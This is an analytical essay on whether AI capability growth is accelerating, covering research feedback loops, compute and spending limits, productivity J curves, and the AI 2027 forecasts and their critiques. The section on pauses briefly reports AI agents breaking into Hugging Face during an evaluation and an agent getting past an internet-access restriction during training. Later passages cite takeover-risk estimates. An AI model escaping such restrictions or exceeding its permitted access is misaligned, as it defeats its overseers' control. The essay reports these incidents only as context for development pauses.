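The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam also cites, suggest that much of the speed-up came from companies increasing their spending and other inputs faster. They do not determine how much of it came from AI itself.

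Growth accounting is the general method for such questions. An economist measures how fast each input grew, multiplies by how strongly output responds to it, and attributes only the remaining output growth to something else. Suppose progress runs at half the growth rate of research inputs. If those inputs used to grow by 50% a year and now grow by 90%, progress speeds up 1.8-fold without any feedback. The answer depends heavily on the assumed response, which is hard to estimate for a field this young.

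METR's finding about compute rules out only one of these inputs, leaving staff numbers, data, computing power for experiments and payments for AI agents. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold each year. dprkay also reads OpenAI's charts as showing that AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 a day. If it kept growing at that pace, it would exceed $7 million a day within a year. OpenAI's true cost may be a tenth of the list price, but three or four more doublings would cancel out that difference.

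Payments for AI agents are hard to classify because they count both as spending and as research done by AI. A company can get more research out of AI by buying more of it or by having a better model. Only better models provide the feedback that a J curve requires, because the gains from buying more AI stop accelerating once the budget does. METR's 80% covers Anthropic's use of AI in general and doesn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of buying more AI.

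### A faster rate or a rising one

A single doubling of the rate of progress is a step up, and keeping even that new rate takes more than one improvement in research tools. If research effort doubles every year and a new AI system doubles everyone's output once, the rate of progress doubles at first in the model of software efficiency used earlier, A = R^r. But the total stock of research, R, soon catches up with the higher effort, and since each further gain takes more research than the last, the advantage fades. The rate is 1.33 times the old one after one year and 1.14 times after two. METR similarly says that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns mean that other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast to produce it.

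Continuing feedback can hold the rate up. Let people and purchased inputs contribute an effort H that grows at a steady rate g, and let AI multiply it by A^a, where a is the percentage by which research speeds up when AI software becomes 1% more efficient. Then

dR/dt = H × A^a = H × R^(ra).

If the product k = ra is below 1, progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − k) times the rate it would have without feedback. If k is 1 or more, no steady rate exists and progress keeps accelerating.

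| Strength of feedback, k | Eventual rate of progress compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

A loop with k = 0.5 would double the rate of progress and leave it there. The increase would come entirely from AI improving AI, but the result would be a steeper exponential, not a faster-than-exponential J curve. A loop with k above 1 would also pass through a doubling, so observing that AI has sped up research is compatible with either outcome.

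Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Naam estimates it would have to be five to ten times stronger. If the threshold is k = 1, his estimate puts k between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback makes progress only 11% to 25% faster in the long run. METR's judgement that AI has made Anthropic's research about two-thirds faster would imply k = 0.4 if that were the long-run rate. The two estimates are closer if much of Anthropic's gain came from buying more AI labour, which belongs in H.

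Both values of k can change. When AI does only part of the research, a is small and k is well below r. As AI does more of it, a rises towards 1 and k rises towards r, so the feedback could become five times stronger even if ideas stayed just as hard to find. Naam's estimate is a good argument that the loop was not self-sustaining in 2026, but it doesn't show that the loop would stay weak once most research was automated. The outcome would then depend on whether r exceeds 1.

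The rate of AECI growth is the most direct public measure of whether progress keeps accelerating, as long as Anthropic's benchmarks, which METR says are increasingly saturated, can still distinguish its best models. The current estimate, based on about a year of models, has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, so a rise from 2 to 2.5 times would be undetectable. A second doubling, to about four times the old rate, would be detectable and would be hard to attribute to a late start with reasoning models.

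## Compute, money and delayed productivity gains

AI progress also depends on companies buying more computing power every year, however much AI contributes to its own development. Those purchases can grow only as fast as money, chips and electricity allow. These inputs are easier to measure than capability, and a very large data centre takes about two years to build, so a shortage should affect orders and construction before it affects test scores.

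### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Computing power is measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Capital spending is money spent on buildings and equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totals it for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

| Input | Latest level | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a leading language model | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (largest known run) | 5-fold a year since 2020 |
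| Computing power of AI chips sold | 20 million H100 equivalents in total by end of 2025 | Quarterly sales up 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 1.5 million H100 equivalents | 3.3-fold a year since August 2024 |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre | Nearly 1 gigawatt | 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024 |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | $107.6 billion a quarter | 2.1-fold in a year |
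| Capital spending by the four companies | Over $210 billion a quarter | 1.84-fold in a year |
| Chip performance per dollar | | 1.49-fold a year since 2023 |

Training compute has grown faster than chip supply because developers have given each leading run a larger share of the available chips and more time. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a rival that starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. If the current trend continues, runs will reach that length around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer and developers didn't compensate with more chips, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold.

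The fivefold trend is also uncertain for the newest models. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, dates from 2025, and companies have disclosed little about their training compute since then.

The leading developers' share of the world's chips can't rise forever either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both companies grew fourfold a year from a combined 20% share while the world's stock kept tripling, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips.

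That supply is still growing quickly, but less quickly than in 2023, when the total computing power of chips sold grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The lull may be over, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports nearly $20 billion of Rubin sales in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Memory is a more likely bottleneck. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the same quarter, mainly because it signed multi-year contracts for memory.

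Based on construction plans, Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. If the capacity of the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would be around 6 million by then, so growth is about to slow unless a larger site opens first.

### Spending cannot outgrow the economy for long

The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. If spending then grew 75% a year from $725 billion, it would reach $1.3 trillion after one year, $2.2 trillion after two, $3.9 trillion after three and $6.8 trillion after four. Epoch AI estimates that $1 trillion is about 3% of American GDP, so $6.8 trillion would be about a fifth of GDP at its present size. Spending could reach that level only if AI had already made the economy much larger.

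Forecasters disagree about how soon growth will slow. In July 2026 UBS expected the big cloud companies' capital spending to grow by 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, which relays a Reuters analysis. From $725 billion, that would mean about $960 billion in 2028, less than half of what 75% annual growth implies. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for 2027. Fitzgerald also thinks a trillion dollars is likely, because the companies have said next year's spending will rise again.

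Epoch AI judged in its 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by the end of the decade, based on limits in power, chips, data and signal delays inside large clusters. That is 400 times the compute of Grok 4, and fivefold annual growth would reach it in a little under four years, in early 2029. In Epoch AI's 2026 analysis, the binding limit is money. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in compute would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop if spending levels off, since companies could keep adding better chips and training new models on the ones they have.

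### Short of chips or short of money

In 2026 the companies were still short of chips. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, and its chief financial officer said demand still exceeded supply. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI. Rental prices would not normally rise if the companies' customers were losing interest.

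Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle to the group and finds that the five spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft's operations covered its spending. Further growth depends more on borrowing, and therefore on investors' willingness to wait for returns.

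Investors' patience showed signs of running out in the autumn. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months (Mint, *AI boom euphoria fades*). The companies still plan to spend more, but investors can bring about the cuts they expect by charging more for loans or selling the shares of companies that keep spending.

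### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Toby Ord expects scaling to yield slower progress even if funding continues. In February 2026, he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected "a bit of slowdown" that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

He starts from the low returns to compute. He told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. The error therefore falls roughly as C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 11% of it. If compute grows fivefold a year, each halving takes between eight and nine years. This is consistent with fast progress, because small reductions in this error have brought large gains in what models can do, but it means that steady gains have depended on exponentially growing inputs.

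Reinforcement learning is one of two other ways developers have found to use compute since 2024. Its rapid growth has to slow once it takes up most of the training budget. In February 2026 Ord thought the compute used for it could grow another tenfold before matching pretraining, and then perhaps tenfold again. Reinforcement learning is also inefficient, because a model may write hundreds of words before it gets feedback on whether its answer was right, whereas pretraining corrects it at every word.

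The other is inference, the computing done each time someone uses a model. Using more computing per question improves the model's answer, but the user pays for it with every question. A benchmark that ignores cost can therefore show steady progress while each success becomes more expensive.

Ord suggests that scaling might become about half as important as it was, but he doesn't predict a plateau, and he allows that researchers may find a new way to use compute. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* first takes up that possibility, noting that the field has already found two such methods. It then argues that growth would continue even without a third. Each year, better algorithms make a given amount of compute about three times as effective, and hardware improves 1.4-fold. Together, they increase effective compute 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, with spending at a constant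 share of the economy.

The two forecasts are closer than they seem. Training compute now grows fivefold a year and algorithms add a threefold gain, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. If that fell to 4.2-fold, the logarithm of effective compute would grow at 53% of its current rate. If capability keeps rising in proportion to that logarithm, the ECI would gain about 7 points a year instead of 14, and time horizons that double every four months would double every seven or eight. Genewein and colleagues give a lower estimate of current growth in effective compute, tenfold a year, which would make the new rate 62% of the old one. In both cases, time horizons would still grow exponentially, with no sign of a ceiling.

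The weak point of the reply is the threefold gain from algorithms. Like Forethought's estimates of the returns to research, this figure comes from years when computing power was growing fast. It could shrink if that growth ended, though AI assistance could raise it. Growth in the ECI had not slowed by September 2026, which doesn't support Ord's expectation of a small slowdown that year, but his main forecast begins in 2027.

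### A gradual bend or a sudden stop

A limit on inputs can produce a gradual S curve or the J curve used in ecology, in which growth continues at full speed until it stops. Which curve results depends partly on what buyers do and partly on how long the chips last.

Suppose that the world's stock of AI computing power has just tripled in a year, that each dollar buys 49% more computing power every year, and that no chips wear out. The table shows how much the stock would then grow each year on three spending paths.

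| Year | Spending grows 75% a year | Spending stays flat | Spending halves, then stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 2 | 2.7-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 3 | 2.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold |

Growth in the stock of computing power slows gradually if spending on chips stays flat and suddenly if spending halves. Even after spending halves, the stock still grows by about half each year, because the old chips keep working and the new ones are better. Real chips wear out, though Google assumes a useful life of six years for its servers and networking equipment. Growth would stop completely only if almost everyone stopped buying chips or something cut off the supply.

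Purchase contracts make a sudden cut in spending less likely in the short run. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. If revenue fell short, it would still face large bills under those contracts, so a company in this position might hold its spending steady for longer than it wanted to and then cut sharply.

An individual developer is more exposed to a loss of funding than the world as a whole. It rents most of its chips, pays for them partly with investors' money and needs some of them to serve customers. If investors stopped funding it, it could cut training first to protect its revenue, and its models might stop improving while the world's stock of chips was still growing.

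### Pauses that bend the curve

Companies also slowed their own work in 2026 for reasons other than shortages. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at its next products for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause, with no end date, on training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

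A pause delays progress without lowering its ceiling. If time horizons double every four months, two weeks without progress would leave them about 8% below trend, far too little for METR's tests to detect. Six months would leave them at just over a third of the trend, an obvious gap. If a company instead shelves a release, charts of public models flatten, but the company still has the better model and can use it for research.

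Someone who fitted an S curve to public results from such a period could easily mistake a safety decision for a technical limit. The curve may also steepen afterwards. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) argues that progress after a plateau can be explosive, because computing power keeps getting cheaper while talent and energy supplies build up. He was writing about plateaus with technical or financial causes, but his argument also applies to pauses. If the world's stock of chips keeps tripling every year, developers who stop for six months could return to 1.7 times as much computing power. The chart would then show a flat stretch followed by a steep rise, much like the start of a new S curve, even if nobody had invented a new method.

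### Why measured productivity can dip

AI's economic effects can follow a different curve from its capability. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson study technologies with many uses, such as computers. Firms that adopt one have to redesign their work, retrain staff and develop new products before it pays off. This effort creates value, but official statistics mostly count it as a cost with no output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, or grows more slowly than it should, and then rises quickly once the effort starts to increase output.

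A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It adopts AI and moves some of them to reorganising the business. Each year a worker spends reorganising creates one unit of know-how, which adds 0.2 units of goods in every later year.

| Year | Workers reorganising | Know-how at start of year | Goods produced | Goods plus new know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
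| 1 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 92 | 102 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 99 | 104 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 105 | 105 |

Statisticians count only the goods, so in their figures output per worker falls by 10% in the first year and then rises by 17% over the next three. Total output, including know-how, never falls and ends up 5% higher. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, and neither error is evidence of how good the AI is.

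Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the effect for earlier technology. When they counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures.

### Evidence from factories and software teams

The best evidence of such a dip from AI comes from American factories. Kristina McElheran and colleagues, in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), used US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. They also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which is consistent with rebuilding their production lines. Older businesses had the largest losses, about a third of which came from abandoning established management practices. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017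 grew faster over time.

The later rise is less certain than the dip because the faster growth was measured among early adopters that survived, which excludes firms that AI had harmed badly enough to close. The size of the dip is also uncertain. A simple comparison gives a loss of about 1.3 percentage points, but correcting for which kinds of firm choose to adopt AI raises the estimate to as much as 60 points. Most of the data predate today's language models, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for how long the current dip will last.

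The software industry has adopted language models fastest, and its coding activity has risen much more than its delivery of software. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reviews 67 sources on AI coding tools. In controlled studies, individual developers completed well-defined tasks 20–56% faster with these tools. But in records covering more than 10,000 developers, merged code changes rose 98% and the time spent reviewing them rose 91%, while organisations' delivery of software stayed flat because code review had become the bottleneck.

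This fits a productivity J curve if teams are still learning how to organise the work. It fits equally well with a lasting limit on how much code people can review, however fast AI writes it. Farrag favours more precise specifications, a remedy that falls between these two explanations, and regards the lack of them as a tighter constraint than the models' ability. The review has a single author and relies partly on industry reports, and much of its evidence concerns older tools. In one of its main sources, a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers were 19% slower with AI, although they had expected to be 24% faster.

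AI capability can progress rapidly while the delivery rate at most companies stays flat. That flat rate is also consistent with METR's finding that AI sped up research at Anthropic, where staff know the tools unusually well and build their work around them.

### How late returns could slow scaling

The productivity J curve can affect capability in one way, through money. AI companies buy chips years before most of their customers see a clear gain, so someone has to fund those purchases in the meantime.

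Suppose that every dollar a company spends on AI returns $1.30 three years later. If spending grows by 75% a year, this year's returns come from a budget less than a fifth the size of today's, so they cover only 24% of current spending. At 25% growth they would cover 67%, and with flat spending 130%. The investment is equally profitable in all three cases, but the fast-growing company appears to be losing large sums and needs outside money for most of its spending. If returns took five years instead of three, they would cover only 8% of spending at 75% growth.

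Customers seem more willing to wait than investors. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget, though many expected to wait years for a payoff. In the November fund managers' survey, only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending. The investors' impatience matters more for growth in training compute, because investors pay for the much larger capacity planned for later years, while customers' budgets pay for the AI they use now.

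Leicht warned in 2024 that disappointing profits could cut funding and cause a temporary plateau. Revenue has since grown far beyond its 2024 level, but so has the spending it has to support. If investors did force a slowdown, it would partly ease the problem, because returns would cover more of the spending. Developers could then resume faster growth once their customers' productivity gains arrived, if those gains were large enough to justify it.

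## Forecasts built on an assumed curve

Anyone who forecasts when AI will reach a distant milestone has to assume how capability will grow until then. When the milestone is many doublings away, that assumption can move the date by decades. The best-documented example of such a forecast is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading company in 2027, and superintelligence follows later that year.

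### Doublings that keep getting shorter

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set out the calculations behind the date. They estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing budget.

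Their simpler model starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes in March 2025, and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth and another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. He gave the remaining 10% to slowing growth, in which each doubling takes 10% longer.

The case that each doubling will take less time than the last rests mainly on a guess about how skills carry over to longer tasks. An agent that can plan and correct its own mistakes for a month may need little extra ability to keep going for two. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks was smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. They were unsure whether this applied to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.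 They also cited METR's finding that doublings had been faster since 2024.

If the first doubling takes t₁ months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

t₁(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

months, and infinitely many take t₁/(1 − d). With t₁ = 4 and d = 0.9, the formula reaches infinity after 40 months. A constant four-month doubling time gives ten doublings in that period, or roughly a thousandfold increase. The accelerating curve passes ten doublings after 26 months and twenty after 35.

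The choice of curve also determines how much the other assumptions matter. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about one and a half working months. Lifland's central estimate was ten years on METR's tasks, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. The table shows when the horizon would reach three of these levels, starting from 15 minutes and a 4.5-month doubling time. It leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as AI's help with research.

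| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 9.9 | 2027 | 2028 | 2031 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 2028 | 2031 | 2039 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 2028 | 2033 | 2055 |

Raising the requirement 10,000-fold, from the top row to the bottom, delays the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by one year on the accelerating curve, five years on the exponential and nearly 25 on the slowing curve. For someone sure of the accelerating curve, the predicted date therefore depends little on how capable a superhuman coder must be.

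For the second model in *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the best scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks, and assumed a ceiling of about 2. The curve reached 1.5, roughly the level of the best human experts, in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed that date by only about half a year. Lifland and Jurkovic then added the months they thought AI would need to cross each remaining gap, such as handling large codebases or working without ready-made feedback.

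Lifland trusted this second model more. Its median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, compared with August 2027 for the time-horizon model. His overall median, which allowed for factors outside both models, was 2030, though he considered 2027, the year in the scenario's title, one of the most likely single years.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal argued that the time-horizon model lacked a strong theoretical basis and did not match past data well, and that people should not base life decisions on it. Many curves fit METR's past results, and the recent speed-up could be a blip or a shift to a faster exponential.

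The accelerating curve reaches an infinite horizon after a time t₁/(1 − d), which does not depend on the present horizon. An AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would therefore get there on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that each doubling time belongs to a level of capability, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If the doubling at 15 minutes takes five months and d is 0.9, the doubling at about a millisecond takes 41 months, and growth from there to 15 minutes takes 30 years.

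This reply removes the paradox, but it also means the curve can be tested against past data. Traced back from a 15-minute horizon in March 2025, the accelerating curve reaches two seconds in mid-2019, while a curve with a constant 4.5-month doubling time reaches it in late 2021. METR's figure for GPT-3, from mid-2020, is about two seconds, so the accelerating curve is a year early and the constant-doubling curve is a year and a half late. The AI Futures Project gives little weight to such old models because METR tested them mostly on a different set of very short tasks.

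titotal also found a bug in how the code estimated AI's help with research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had progress running at about 3.1 times its normal speed, when Lifland and Jurkovic had intended 1.9. Fixing this alone delayed the median by nine months. It also made the accelerating curve fit past horizons much better and the exponential fit them worse. The team called the better fit lucky, since they had not run this check before publication.

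They defend the curve mainly by arguing that, because time horizons are measured in human working time, an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. A quantity that reaches infinity at a finite level of computing power must grow superexponentially on the way. METR's researchers had made the same argument. Lifland illustrates it with human programmers sped up 100-fold, who could try a task 100 times in the time a normal programmer tries once. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and they can recognise a correct result, they succeed 87% of the time, however long the task. Another physicist, commenting on the AI Futures Project blog, called superexponentials "unphysical" and rejected the inference that the trend must reach infinity.

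The defence is reasonable for this measure if AI eventually surpasses people at every task length. But it shows only that the curve must bend upward sometime before then, not that the bend begins at 15 minutes or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

Lifland's own intuitions suggest a later bend, with substantial acceleration beginning only when horizons reach weeks or months. He estimated how hard various doublings would be before he checked what his answers implied for d. Comparing steps of a few hours with steps of a few weeks implied a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years implied about 0.7. The team found no equally simple formula that fitted these intuitions better, so they kept a constant d, with a median of 0.92. Small changes in d have large effects. With a first doubling of four months, the formula gives an infinite horizon after 40 months at d = 0.9,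 50 months at 0.92 and 80 months at 0.95.

The curve also describes growth relative to effective compute, not calendar time. If effective compute goes through half as many tenfold increases per year, each doubling takes twice as long, and the 40 months become 80. A forecaster can therefore accept the accelerating curve and still expect late dates if they think spending on chips will slow.

After the exchange, the team thought they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%. *The practical value of flawed models* instead describes setting that probability to about zero when experimenting with the code, but still defends publishing such models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

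### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times since, first towards later ones and then back.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Source of estimate | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Time-horizon model, Lifland's inputs | August 2027 |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Same model, revised | February 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | AI Futures Model | May 2031 |
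| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland | 2027 |

These rows are not a single series, because the milestones differ and some estimates are personal judgements. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher can do every part of AI research, which is a harder milestone. The last change is therefore larger than it looks. Lifland's previous median for that milestone was around 2030.

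A better treatment of diminishing returns to research accounted for 13 months of the May 2025 delay in the time-horizon model's median. A change to the disputed curve, which made superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, added only five. After further fixes, the median was November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to 30%.

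AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his own date as "around 2030". He added that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when they published the scenario.

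In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. In the comment thread, a team member said that a clearly superexponential METR trend would justify much shorter timelines still.

By August 2026 the team was looking for ways to forecast without time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that they do not know what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also say that disagreement about superexponential growth can produce "vastly different predictions". Their preferred alternative uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double and extend that trend to the uplift expected of an automated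 coder.

This method still assumes a curve. Suppose that uplift rose from 1.5 to 2 in six months, so that uplift minus one doubled from 0.5 to 1. At a constant doubling time, uplift would reach 9 after another 18 months. It would take just under 15 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and nearly 22 if each took 10% more. The three estimates are close because the milestone is only three doublings away. The method's practical advantage is that it needs less extrapolation.

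The November 2026 update followed METR's report of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic. Zvi reports that everyone on the team who gave a forecast now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had put the chance of acceleration as fast as METR found at only about 4%. If METR was right, the AI-driven part of the speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

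### Christiano and the sceptics

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in the same month but did not publish a fitted curve. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) predicts that AI capabilities will improve much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research as it has already begun to automate mathematics.

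Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's forecast, which gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if there is no slowdown. Christiano separately puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but unlike the first figure, this is not an estimate of how soon AI will advance.

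Christiano's forecast relies on a mechanism, which is an advantage over extending a line. But it states no growth formula, so nobody can run it backward through 2024 and 2025, as titotal did with the AI 2027 model, to check it against actual progress.

Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He criticises people who changed their forecasts sharply after METR's report, because AI companies had already been describing much the same acceleration.

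A forecaster can also expect short timelines without assuming a J curve. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that horizon growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing power. Its median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, is still only three years away.

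Naam replies to the steep forecasts with data on real work. He calculates that the AI 2027 scenario overestimated the length of tasks that AI can complete inside AI companies by a factor of more than 100. Lifland had allowed for some of this gap by requiring a superhuman coder to have a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks, 20 times the six months he thought it needed on real work.

Raising that allowance to 100-fold would require another 2.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the milestone would come about ten months later. On the accelerating curve, those doublings would come near the end, when each takes less than a month, so the delay would be under two months. The same evidence from real tasks should therefore shift an exponential forecast several times as far as a superexponential one. Naam's finding that real-task horizons grow more slowly is a stronger objection, because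 it casts doubt on the growth rate itself.

Marcus rejects the whole approach. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (November 2025), he called the scenario conceivable but vastly less likely than other outcomes. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Others can check this prediction then, although people will disagree about what counts as AGI.

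### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

Most surveys and forecasting platforms collect dates or probabilities, not growth curves. Each respondent may have a curve in mind, but the published median doesn't show it.

AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition of AGI. Answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or when its probability would reach a given level. The same survey a year earlier had produced medians of 2060 and 2164. ChatGPT appeared in the year between, and the medians fell by 13 and 48 years, far more than one year of new data would justify if the original answers had rested on a careful model.

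In December 2025, the AI Futures Project wrote that an aggregate of forecasts from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The most optimistic AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave dates of 2027 and 2028. The platforms' forecasts were much closer to the companies' than to the academics', though these groups were answering somewhat different questions.

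The academics' record on nearer milestones is also poor. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that the experts surveyed in 2023 did not expect AI to write simple Python programs until 2025, although it could probably do so already. This suggests many respondents had not looked closely at the latest systems. One such error is weak evidence about their 2047 estimate, but it is a reason not to treat their late dates as a neutral starting point.

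Company leaders' forecasts have often been too vague to score. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that within two or three years an hour's conversation with an AI might resemble one with a generally well-educated person. Many people would say this has happened, but he specified no test. Anthropic's later prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 has a similar problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, but argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true and calls for more precise intermediate predictions. Without those, outsiders can't tell whether a forecast is on track until its final date.

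### Which forecasts erred more

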